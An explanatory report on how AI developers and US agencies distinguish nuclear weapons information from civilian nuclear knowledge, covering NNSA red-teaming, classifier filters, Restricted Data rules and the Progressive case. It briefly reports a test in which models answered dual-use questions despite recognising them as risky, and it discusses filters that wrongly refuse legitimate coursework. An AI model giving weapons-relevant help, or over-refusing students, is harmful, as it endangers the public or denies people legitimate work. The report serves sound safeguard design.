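# Separating nuclear weapons content from civilian nuclear content in AI safeguards

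## Why nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear work are hard to tell apart in text

Companies that build large language models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, want their models to refuse help with nuclear weapons but still help a student with a reactor physics problem, a hospital physicist with a radiation dose and a journalist with an arms treaty. The AI industry calls the measures that enforce such a policy "safeguards". Nuclear specialists already used that word for the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Chemistry and biology pose a similar problem, but the nuclear field is unusual in having an official line between open and secret knowledge that long predates chatbots. Congress drew that line in 1946, when it made a large body of nuclear information secret by statute, in a category called Restricted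 Data.

### One physics, several uses

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, it can split the nucleus, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. A nuclear reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to generate electricity. In a weapon, the reaction grows so fast that the energy is released in a burst. Reactors and weapons are engineered very differently, but the physics of both depends on how likely a neutron is to cause a fission, how many neutrons escape, and how the number of neutrons changes over time. Reactor engineers and weapons physicists learn these basics from the same introductory textbooks.

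Civilian and weapons work also use overlapping materials. Natural uranium contains only a small share of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need modestly enriched fuel and a uranium weapon needs far more enrichment, but the underlying technology is the same. Some of the uranium in a running reactor turns into plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium and the leftover uranium from the waste in used fuel. France does this to make new fuel, but separated plutonium can also go into a bomb. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. US law groups plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium together as special nuclear material.

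Medicine relies on some of the same technology and materials as nuclear weapons work. Research reactors make many of the radioactive isotopes that doctors use to image organs and treat tumors, and producers of the most widely used imaging isotope used highly enriched uranium for decades.

Text is a poor guide to purpose. A word like "enrichment" names a process rather than its purpose, so it appears in a utility's fuel contract, a briefing for arms inspectors and a weapons program's plans. Historians, novelists and worried voters often write about nuclear bombs with no wish to build one, while a question that bears directly on producing weapons material may not mention weapons. The difference often lies in the asker's situation and intention, and a chatbot's only evidence of these is what the asker has typed.

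### The agencies that hold the secrets

The US Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons complex and also funds much of the country's reactor research, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors. After the Second World War, Congress moved the bomb program from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and the Energy Department later inherited the commission's weapons work and most of its authority over nuclear secrets. The department's Office of Classification writes the rules on which nuclear information is secret and decides what the government may release. The department's *Nuclear Security* page places deterrence, the peaceful use of nuclear technology and nonproliferation (preventing the spread of nuclear weapons) within a single mission.

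The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, maintains the country's warheads, works against proliferation and prepares for nuclear emergencies. Its staff therefore know what would and would not help a weapons program, which hardly anyone outside government can know as well. The department also owns 17 national laboratories. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the weapons laboratories, while others, such as Argonne and Idaho, do mostly civilian research. Laboratory scientists produce much of the secret information, and trained reviewers at the laboratories check papers for it before publication.

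Most employees of an AI company hold no security clearance, so they are not allowed to read the material that would show them exactly which information is dangerous. Anthropic said it turned to NNSA because the sensitivity of weapons information makes the risk hard for a private company to assess alone. In 2025 NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the agency could lawfully share, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter.

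### What a filter does, and how it fails

Developers can train a model to decline certain requests, and many also add a filter, a separate AI system that scores a conversation as concerning or benign. The industry usually calls this filter a classifier, a word that readers may confuse with the officials who classify documents. Anthropic compares its own to the spam filter in an email account. In a typical design, the filter gives the text a number, and the developer chooses a threshold. If the number is above the threshold, the system blocks the answer or flags the exchange for a closer look.

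A recent chemistry test suggests why a developer might not want to rely on a model's own judgment. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, wrote 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm and put them to about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Even when a model recognized a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers had expected refusals to rise with a question's risk and fall with its benefit, but found no such pattern. The result shows that a model can notice that a question is sensitive without acting sensibly on it, though nuclear questions may differ because developers train models on them separately.

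A filter can run on the user's input, the model's output, or stored conversations. An input filter can stop a request before the model starts to answer, but it has only the question to work with, and the same question can call for a harmless overview or a detailed procedure. An output filter scores the help actually given, but it often has to work on half-finished text because chatbots display answers as they generate them. A filter on stored conversations has the whole exchange, including any drift from one topic to another over many turns. The user has already read the answers by then, so this filter is useful for finding accounts that need investigation. Developers can combine these positions.

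A filter can make two kinds of error, wherever it is placed. It can flag a benign request, such as an engineering student asking for help with coursework on keeping a reactor's power steady. This is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of benign conversations that the filter flags. It can also miss a concerning request, such as a user asking for help making a working nuclear explosive. The detection rate is the share of concerning conversations that the filter catches. For a given filter, lowering the threshold for flagging catches more weapons requests but also flags more students. Anthropic describes both problems, refusing nuclear engineering coursework and inadvertently helping bad actors.

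These two requests are easy to sort, and a filter that handled only such pairs would be of little use. The hard cases lie between them, where a legitimate specialist and a proliferator could send the same sentence. A better filter can only partly solve these cases, because the text may not contain the information needed to tell the two senders apart.

### How the US government came to test AI models for nuclear risk

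Federal work on the question began with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Biden told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological or chemical threats. By April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) were red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to draw dangerous information out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that the work took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model. The company did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

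A firmer mandate followed in October 2024, when the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI that the 2023 order had called for. It gave NNSA 120 days to develop a capability for rapid, systematic testing of whether AI models could "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. NNSA was to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the AI Safety Institute, a testing center in the Commerce Department. The R Street Institute, a think tank, noted that the mandate covered classified and unclassified testing, red-teaming, and the secure transfer of models.

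The memorandum also divided the work by subject. As AIP, the American Institute of Physics, summarized it, the Commerce institute would run voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, while the Energy Department took nuclear risks and owed the president a yearly report on them. The Department of Energy, in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*, described NNSA as the lead for nuclear and radiological testing on behalf of the whole government. The split follows from the secrecy rules. A tester who wants to know whether a model has produced a real weapons secret must be allowed to know the secret, and the staff of an unclassified testing program are not. To connect the two sides, the Commerce institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS in November 2024. Its first members, which NIST listed in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes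 New U.S. Government Taskforce*, included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, houses the institute.)

Within days of the November 2024 election, Axios asked whether the safety testing partnerships would survive. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office in January 2025, but the nuclear partnership survived, at least for a time. Trump left the 2024 memorandum in place, and NNSA's work with Anthropic continued under the new administration and grew from testing models into building a filter.

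In June 2026, Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The replacement mainly covers how the military and the intelligence agencies should adopt AI. Its public text gives the Energy Secretary a role in partnerships with AI companies, which may include joint red-teaming, but the stated purpose of these partnerships is to secure American AI technology, for example against copying by outsiders. The public text doesn't require anyone to test models for nuclear risk. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which could include such a requirement.

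An executive order from the same week, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up government testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. NSA and other agencies develop a classified benchmark, and developers may volunteer access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not mention nuclear risk, and it bars reading its testing provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of NSA both sets the secret threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. A nuclear test with secret criteria has the same weakness. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News'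 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The nuclear testing visible in late 2026 is done under voluntary arrangements. The Commerce center, which has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), signed agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these agreements support testing in classified environments. Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The center focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so its nuclear expertise has to come through TRAINS. The Energy Department's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists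 adversarial testing of AI against nuclear threats among the department's activities, but it was last revised in May 2026, a month before Trump rescinded the memorandum, so it is weak evidence of what NNSA does now.

Voluntary arrangements also depend on a good relationship between the parties. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk. Many federal agencies kept using Claude (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), and the dispute went to court.

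### A line for documents, a line for conversations

The expertise NNSA brings to this work developed around keeping information secret. An official who classifies a document decides whether a given fact in it is secret, regardless of who is asking for the document or why.

A filter instead has to score an exchange in which one party is getting help. A model trained only on public text might never produce a secret but could still help a weapons program by finding the right open papers, explaining them at the reader's level and pointing out mistakes. Congress did not have this kind of help in mind when it wrote the law. Conversely, a curious person can ask about a classified subject and learn nothing beyond what an encyclopedia prints.

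Still, a developer has good reason to want the official line, because experts with access to the secrets drew it and have decades of practice applying it to real documents. Whether a line drawn for documents and secrets also works for conversations and assistance depends a good deal on whether the danger comes from particular facts the government has kept secret or from patient guidance through facts that are already public.

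## How US regulations decide which nuclear information is secret

Most US government secrets begin with an official's decision. Under the executive order that covers military plans, diplomatic cables and intelligence reports, an official judges that disclosure would damage national security, marks the document, and usually sets a date on which the secrecy ends. Nuclear information is instead secret by default. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954, Congress made a whole field of knowledge secret until someone with authority decides otherwise.

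### What counts as Restricted Data

The Energy Department carries out the Act through a regulation called Part 1045, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Under the definition there, Restricted Data means all data concerning any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and certain forms of enriched uranium)
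- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

The definition leaves out only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

Read literally, the item on energy covers the workings of an ordinary power station, because American power reactors run on enriched uranium. This information is open today only because officials have declassified it. The definition also has no exception for data that a university, a company or a foreign government produced.

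Some information leaves the Restricted Data category without becoming public. The Energy and Defense departments can jointly move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. A similar category holds information about other countries' nuclear programs, so that intelligence agencies can handle it much like their other secrets.

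People often describe Restricted Data as "born secret" or "born classified". According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all atomic energy information was born classified in the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first bombs, and nobody gave much thought to principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over. Under Part 1045, a new finding that fits the definition still counts as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification has ruled on it. If a classification reviewer, the trained person who checks documents for secrets, finds no classification guide or other official instruction that covers a paper, the question goes to the director, who has 90 days to answer. In the meantime, everyone must protect the paper as at least Secret, the middle of three levels.

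The idea is most contentious when it applies to people who never worked for the government. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can declare privately produced information to be Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that it has made such a decision, but it need not reveal any details.

Courts have never settled how far this power goes. In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though its author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows such a ban.

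Part 1045 applies to any person or company that generates information with the potential to be Restricted Data, and it has no provision on AI. If a model derived a weapon detail from public physics, the rule's wording might mean that the company running the model held Restricted Data, even though nobody had leaked it. It is unclear whether the department would take that view, or whether the secretary would first have to sign a determination.

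### From a new finding to a decision

A new finding that fits the definition stays secret only if the director also concludes that its release could reasonably be expected to cause what the Act calls "undue risk to the common defense and security". Part 1045 sets out how to reach that conclusion.

The director first considers what the rules prohibit. Officials may not classify information, or keep it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. They may not assign an improper classification level to limit who sees it. They also may not withhold information that bears solely on the physical environment or on the health and safety of workers and the public. For example, they could not withhold a study of radiation doses around a plant, but perhaps they could if it also revealed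 a classified production figure.

The director then considers the presumptions, which are two lists of subject areas, one normally secret and one normally open. A presumption holds "as a rule, but not necessarily in every case", and anyone arguing for a different answer has to start from it.

Finally, the director weighs seven criteria. Four of them concern harm that publication might do:

- It could help others develop countermeasures to a US weapon, or put the weapon at risk in some other way.
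- It could significantly help potential adversaries to acquire or improve nuclear weapons, produce material for them, or make other military use of nuclear energy.
- It could help terrorists to build a nuclear weapon, produce nuclear material or use special nuclear material in an attack.
- It could damage US foreign relations.

The other three can favor openness:

- The information may be so widely known, or so obvious to a knowledgeable observer, that classifying it would make the secrecy system less credible.
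- Publication may benefit the public, for example through education, public debate or economic growth.
- Publication may make a government program cheaper to run or more acceptable to the public.

Part 1045 attaches no weights to these criteria, so two careful officials could disagree about the same fact. The wording does give a few hints about how to weigh them. For example, help to a hostile state has to be significant to count, while the criterion on terrorists has no such qualifier.

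The criterion on wide knowledge matters most to anyone who wants to use the official boundary between secret and open information for another purpose, because it protects the credibility of the classification system and is unrelated to how dangerous the information is. A fact can be useful to a weapons program and still be open because every specialist already knows it. The criterion on foreign relations can have the opposite effect, adding to the case for secrecy even when a fact would not help anyone build a weapon.

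If this analysis leaves significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. A new finding is secret while officials consider it, but afterward they need a solid case to keep it secret.

As written, the rule about doubt applies only to this first decision. A different official, the head of the department's environment, health, safety and security office, decides whether to declassify existing Restricted Data. That official evaluates the same criteria but is not explicitly told to resolve doubt in favor of release, so information that is already classified may be somewhat harder to release than new information.

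Restricted Data is also never declassified automatically on a set date. The department must review its classification guides at least every five years, and any member of the public may propose that it declassify something. Someone who is denied a document can appeal within the department, but the interagency panel that hears final appeals over ordinary classified information has no authority over Restricted Data.

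Outsiders can read all these rules but see little of how officials apply them. When the Department of Energy (2018) rewrote Part 1045, it dropped a requirement to justify departures from the presumptions separately, reasoning that the director would do so anyway while weighing the criteria. It also dropped an annual report because it had received only one request for it since 1997. A company would therefore have no regular published record of how often the presumptions hold.

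### The areas presumed secret and open

The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* lists six areas presumed secret and fourteen presumed open. The table shows all six secret areas beside the main open ones.

| Field | Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science and medicine | No area listed | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, engineering, materials science, biology, medicine |
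| Weapon design | Detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | The fact that weapons have certain safety features; generic effects of nuclear weapons |
| Weapon security | Weaknesses of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use | No area listed |
| Deployment and testing | Logistics and operational performance, such as specific deployments and yields | The fact, time, place and approximate yield of US nuclear tests |
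| Material properties | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful only for weapons work | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their alloys and compounds at standard temperature and pressure |
| Production of nuclear material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory of operation; reprocessing technology that gives away no classified production rates or inventories |
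| Reactors | Features of military reactors, above all naval ones, that civilian power reactors neither share nor need | Civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except enrichment technology |
| Fusion | No area listed | Magnetic confinement fusion |
| Health, safety and environment | No area listed | Information solely about public and worker health and safety, or environmental quality |

In several rows, the same topic appears as both open and secret. A general description of how a plant produces nuclear material is open, but details of a critical step are secret. A test's yield is open when given as a range, but the exact figure may be secret. Because secrecy often depends on how specific the information is, a filter that sorted conversations only by topic would treat many of them differently from the official rules.

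Part 1045 also states that the lists cover only some nuclear subjects. Magnetic confinement fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, is listed as an open area. The other main approach to fusion energy, which compresses a small pellet of fuel, often with lasers, is on neither list. For a subject on neither list, the director has to rely on the criteria, starting at most from the broad presumption for basic science.

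### Four subjects put through the test

Questions about medical isotopes mostly fall outside the classification system. The radioactive isotopes that doctors use for scans and treatment are generally not special nuclear material, so information about a patient's dose or how an isotope moves through the body does not fit the definition of Restricted Data. Information about producing the isotopes comes closer to that definition because production involves reactors and enriched uranium. But the presumptions favor openness for medicine and for reactor products that reveal no classified production rates, and the public benefit is clear. The information most likely to be secret is how an enrichment plant made the uranium.

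Civilian reactor physics fits the definition, because a power reactor uses special nuclear material to produce energy. It is open because officials declassified it and because the presumptions now favor openness for both physics and civilian power reactors. The criteria also favor openness, because reactor physics is in university textbooks and an industry depends on it.

New information in a previously declassified area is still not guaranteed to be open. The director may consider whether it needs protection, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. In practice, a student's question about keeping a reactor stable is very unlikely to involve such information.

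Naval reactors work on the same physics as civilian power reactors, but US regulations presume that features of military reactors are secret if they are "not common to or required for civilian power reactors". An official therefore has to compare the two kinds of reactor. If civilian companies began to build reactors with a feature that only submarines had used, the presumption would no longer cover that feature.

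Details of a submarine's reactor could help an adversary build better submarines or counter American ones. Part 1045 counts this as harm, even if the details would bring nobody closer to a bomb. An AI developer worried about the spread of nuclear weapons might treat questions about submarine reactors as much less serious than questions about producing weapons material, although both may concern Restricted Data.

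The hardest of the four subjects is how materials behave under weapon conditions. Ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure are presumed open. Properties of materials under the conditions inside a nuclear explosion are presumed secret, but only if they are "principally useful only for design and analysis of nuclear weapons". Neither presumption directly addresses the wide range of temperatures and pressures in between.

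The phrase "principally useful only" also makes the decision depend on how the information can be used. Planetary scientists study matter at enormous pressures to learn what lies inside giant planets, and astrophysicists study it at still greater extremes. If a new measurement is valuable in those fields, the director has a reason to favor openness that the temperature and pressure alone would not provide. The director can ask colleagues about other uses and take weeks to decide, which a filter cannot do.

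### How the line has moved since 1946

Congress created Restricted Data when the United States was trying to maintain a monopoly on nuclear technology, according to a 1992 policy study for the Department of Energy. The 1946 Act set a correspondingly strict test for release, under which officials could release only data whose publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security. In 1954 Congress changed the test to publication "without undue risk", which allows officials to accept some risk in return for a benefit. The Federation of American Scientists' *A summary of declassification policies for the different categories of classified information* quotes both Acts.

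By then the United States had lost its monopoly, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949. Congress also wanted private companies to build power reactors, which they could hardly do if the basic engineering stayed secret. The Atomic Energy Commission then made the first large release in the mid-1950s, opening most of its information on civilian power reactors. American scientists presented much of this work in August 1955 at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The United States opened its magnetic fusion research at a second Geneva conference in 1958, and magnetic fusion is still on the list of open areas.

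Officials made the reactor information public even though it could still help a country that wanted plutonium. They had come to think that electricity, trade and influence abroad were worth the risk, and the law now let them act on that judgment. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, the department still has a duty to declassify whatever it can publish without undue risk and to keep the rest under continuous review. *Policy of Commission*, another section of the Code, states that the spread of scientific and technical information about atomic energy should be "permitted and encouraged" as far as defense and security allow.

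The next large change came after the Cold War. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 US nuclear tests that the government had never announced. A broader review of classification policy followed and produced a report in January 1997. In December 1997 the Department of Energy issued the first version of Part 1045. According to the department's later account, the rule included measures to make the system more open and accountable, including published classification criteria and a way for people to challenge decisions.

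In 1998, however, Congress worried that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets as they declassified old files in bulk, so it required extra checks for Restricted Data before such files could become public.

Officials have continued to declassify individual facts about subjects that are presumed secret, while the rest of the subject remains presumed secret. Specific deployments are presumed secret, for example, but the Federation of American Scientists lists a November 2004 declassification concerning the strategic warheads that the United States had deployed at the end of 2003.

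For years the department also published a running list of its declassification decisions. The 2001 edition, the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946 to the Present* (2001), opens with a notice that it offers historical perspective and that classification guides are for making actual decisions. The department marked the 2002 edition, the last in the series, "Official Use Only" and did not publish it. A private group obtained its 169 pages through a freedom of information request, as described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009).

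Restricted Data remains legally secret after an unauthorized release, although officials will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. A fact can therefore appear on a public website, and in the text used to train an AI model, and still be officially secret.

### The attempt in 2026 to give the rules an expiry date

In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department and three other agencies to put expiry dates into regulations issued under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. In response, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule on May 29, 2026, covering 28 parts of its regulations. Most would have expired after one year unless the department extended them. Part 1045 was one of seven that got five years, because they help the department protect its staff, facilities, materials and information. The energy secretary could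 have extended the date repeatedly, by up to five years at a time, and the department would have had to ask for public comment before letting any regulation lapse. The department argued that promising to review old rules does not by itself give an agency enough incentive to do it.

The department withdrew the rule on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect. It had used a fast procedure for changes that it expects nobody to oppose, and had promised to withdraw the rule if serious objections arrived by June 29. A group of state attorneys general filed *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled “Zero-Based Regulating”* (2026) that day. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), one commenter objected that regulations could expire automatically even if the department failed to hold the comment periods it had promised.

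The expiry date could still return. On the day the Department of Energy issued the rule, it also published *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a proposal with identical terms that goes through the ordinary procedure. Foley & Lardner reported in July that the proposal was still pending and that the department had given no timetable. The department appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

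If Part 1045 lapsed, no nuclear secrets would become public, because the Act itself makes Restricted Data secret. The Act also requires the release of information that carries no undue risk. But the detailed limits on secrecy are in the regulation: the ban on classifying pure health and safety information, the list of areas presumed open, and the rule that significant doubt prevents classification. Losing them would therefore matter more to civilian researchers, and to any company trying to work out from public documents which nuclear subjects are safe to discuss, than to the officials who keep the secrets.

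## How reviewers apply secrecy rules to documents, and what a filter can copy

The criteria and presumptions in Part 1045 help the director of the Office of Classification decide whether a type of information is secret, but they are of little direct use to a laboratory that needs to know whether a 60-page report can go to a conference. The Energy Department therefore turns its decisions into classification guides, which trained reviewers apply to individual documents. A filter does a similar job, applying earlier decisions to new text.

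### Guides and the people who use them

A classification guide is an approved set of detailed instructions, usually for a single system, project or program. Each entry lists a specific piece of information and whether it is classified. If it is, the guide also gives the level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and the legal category, such as Restricted Data. The reviewer only has to work out whether the document reveals a fact that the guide lists as classified, because the director has already judged whether that fact would help a foreign weapons program.

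This still takes expertise, because authors rarely use a guide's exact wording and can reveal a number through a graph or a comparison. The Code of Federal Regulations limits reviewers to subjects they know professionally and requires them to retrain every two years. Some reviewers work for the contractors that run the laboratories. On the front page of a classified document, reviewers write the name of the guide they used so that others can trace the decision.

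A reviewer can mark a document as secret but normally cannot declassify one. If an author wants to publish something that might contain Restricted Data, the director or another authorized Department of Energy official has to check it first. Before 2018, people had to submit anything they believed might be Restricted Data. The department changed this to anything that potentially contains it, reasoning that the holder's belief may be unreliable.

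If no guide seems to apply, the reviewer asks the agency's manager for Restricted Data, who may know of another guide, before the question goes to the director. The director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance already makes the information classified, or up to 90 days if a new decision is needed. The result goes into the guides where appropriate, so later reviewers can look it up. In the meantime, the information must be protected at least as Secret. The minimum was Confidential until 2018, when the department raised it because most Restricted Data is Secret.

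A physicist who can wait three months to publish can tolerate a rule that treats every unfamiliar case as secret. A chatbot that followed the same rule would refuse to help many students and engineers, because people constantly phrase ordinary nuclear questions in new ways.

An AI developer cannot simply ask for the guides, because many are classified and agencies must limit even the unclassified ones to people who need them for their work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, as it stood in August 2026. There is a partial precedent for sharing with private companies that hold permits for access to Restricted Data. The department gives each of them an unclassified guide to the areas of nuclear energy research that it has declassified, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review, classification and marking of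 classified information*. The edition of the guide named in that regulation dates from August 1998. An up-to-date list of open areas could help an AI developer avoid blocking legitimate questions, even if the government never shared the list of secret ones.

### When open facts add up to a secret

A reviewer who checks each sentence separately could miss a secret that several sentences reveal only when read together. Part 1045 covers two ways this can happen.

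A reviewer can classify a document by association if it combines public facts in a specific way that makes a classified statement. For example, the name of an air base and the existence of a type of bomb may both be public, but a sentence that places the bomb at the base may reveal a secret deployment.

Classification by compilation applies to a large number of open facts, often similar ones, whose selection, arrangement or completeness can add enough value to make the whole collection secret. A bibliography might list only published papers, but if an expert chose them from thousands because they were correct and relevant to weapons, the choice itself would be informative. A reviewer can classify a compilation only if a guide has an entry that covers it. Otherwise the decision on Restricted Data goes to the director. Documents classified this way never carry separate markings for each paragraph,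 presumably because no single paragraph contains the secret.

Both ideas matter for AI because people often use chatbots to combine sources. A model can read dozens of papers, discard the irrelevant ones, reconcile their notation and present the rest in order. Officials could still classify the resulting answer as a whole, even if every sentence in it had a harmless public source. A filter that scores sentences one by one cannot detect this. It has to score the whole answer, and often the whole conversation, because a user may ask for the parts over many turns.

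Even then, the filter would need a standard for how much combining is too much. Part 1045 sets no threshold for the number of facts or the completeness of a collection. The director decides difficult cases individually, and most of the guide entries on compilation are not public. A developer can copy the principle that a collection may be more sensitive than its parts, but has to set the threshold itself or get help from someone with access.

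### Secrets that are already public

A leak does not declassify a nuclear secret, so people with access to Restricted Data must follow a no-comment rule. If something in print or online seems to contain a secret, they may not confirm that it does, say whether it is accurate, or add to it.

According to Part 1045, a comment can do more damage than the original disclosure because it confirms where the secret is, that it is classified, or that it is correct. Public writing on nuclear weapons mixes facts with guesses and mistakes, and an outsider may find it hard to tell them apart. An official who corrected a single number would help every reader do so. People with access must also send their own new documents for review if they borrow from public material that may be classified.

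The rule makes it harder for the government to help AI developers. A developer might ask officials which pages in a collection of web pages contain real secrets, so that it can remove them from a model's training data. An official who answered would confirm the secrets to people with no right to know them. Similarly, if a model produces a correct weapon detail during government testing, a tester who told the developer it was correct would reveal the secret.

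The no-comment rule does not bind people without access, which includes most employees of AI companies. It does not prevent a chatbot from telling a user which of two published accounts is more plausible, which an official could not do. A developer could still borrow its reasoning, since a request to check or correct technical claims about weapons may deserve more caution than a request to summarize published history, even when both concern the same public article.

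### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction against *The Progressive*, a political magazine, in its best-known attempt to suppress a secret assembled from public sources. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees for his article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The government offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data. The magazine refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, an account of the dispute.

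The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, with an argument that resembled classification by association. It conceded that much of the science was public but said the article set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9 (Warren, 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*) and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month.

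Warren was reluctant to stop the article because American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, and he knew of no earlier order of this kind. But he compared the harm to press freedom if he wrongly stopped it with the risk that wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war, in which case, as quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, "the right to publish becomes moot". This reasoning gives enormous weight to a small chance of catastrophe, and a developer who applied it to every nuclear question would block a great deal.

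The secret then began to come out elsewhere. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn and pointed to published sources that revealed it. The Energy Department classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Parker, 2009). *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) discusses the magazine's request that Warren lift the injunction because "the secret is out". Warren kept the injunction in place. In September a newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that disclosed the secret, and other papers threatened to follow.

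The government then dropped its case, and the appeals court canceled the injunction. That injunction and the first order had together blocked the article for more than six months. The magazine published it in November.

Parker considers Warren's opinion a precedent for later secrecy decisions, but it is a weak one because it came from a single trial judge at a preliminary stage and the appeals court set the injunction aside. The case is better evidence about practice than about law. The government won an injunction but still could not keep the secret, because other people could assemble it from the same public sources and the attempt to suppress the article gave them a reason to try.

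### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

A model that combined public sources into a weapon secret would be doing roughly what Morland did. If the energy secretary or deputy secretary used their power over privately generated information to declare the model's answer Restricted Data, the company would have to treat the answer as secret unless it won a court challenge.

The status of text that no official has examined is less clear. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, a commentary from Princeton University, argue that an answer explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well be Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it, even if all its sources are public. They see a high chance of legal liability. The *Progressive* case offers only limited support for this view. Warren's injunction covered the information in the article that the energy secretary had designated as Restricted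 Data, so he did not have to rule on unexamined text.

Liability would also depend on what the company knew or intended. The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. Zhang and Henderson point out that Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the danger of the article. They suggest that a court could likewise infer it from AI companies' public warnings about nuclear risk. A company could reply that it had taken the warnings seriously and built a filter with the government's help. No court appears to have considered either argument.

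The commentary also distinguishes between models according to whether the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone can run and modify a model whose weights are published. Zhang and Henderson think that if people could extract a secret from published weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data. If a company keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. On this theory, a working filter would affect a model's legal status as well as its safety.

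Free speech law, by contrast, may limit secrecy rules. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, but probably not the model's weights. They also regard classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, though they treat the Atomic Energy Act as an administrative precedent for it. Their analysis is also commentary, and the courts have not settled the question.

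Part 1045 would be very hard to apply literally to a chatbot. Anyone who generates text that may contain Restricted Data must have it reviewed before releasing it publicly, and the rule covers electronic text in transit. If an answer to a user counts as public release, a company would have to hold back every answer that may contain Restricted Data until an official had read it. The Department of Energy evidently had a different situation in mind. In 2018 it wrote that very few private entities had access to Restricted Data, and its examples were permit holders and companies working with isotope separation.

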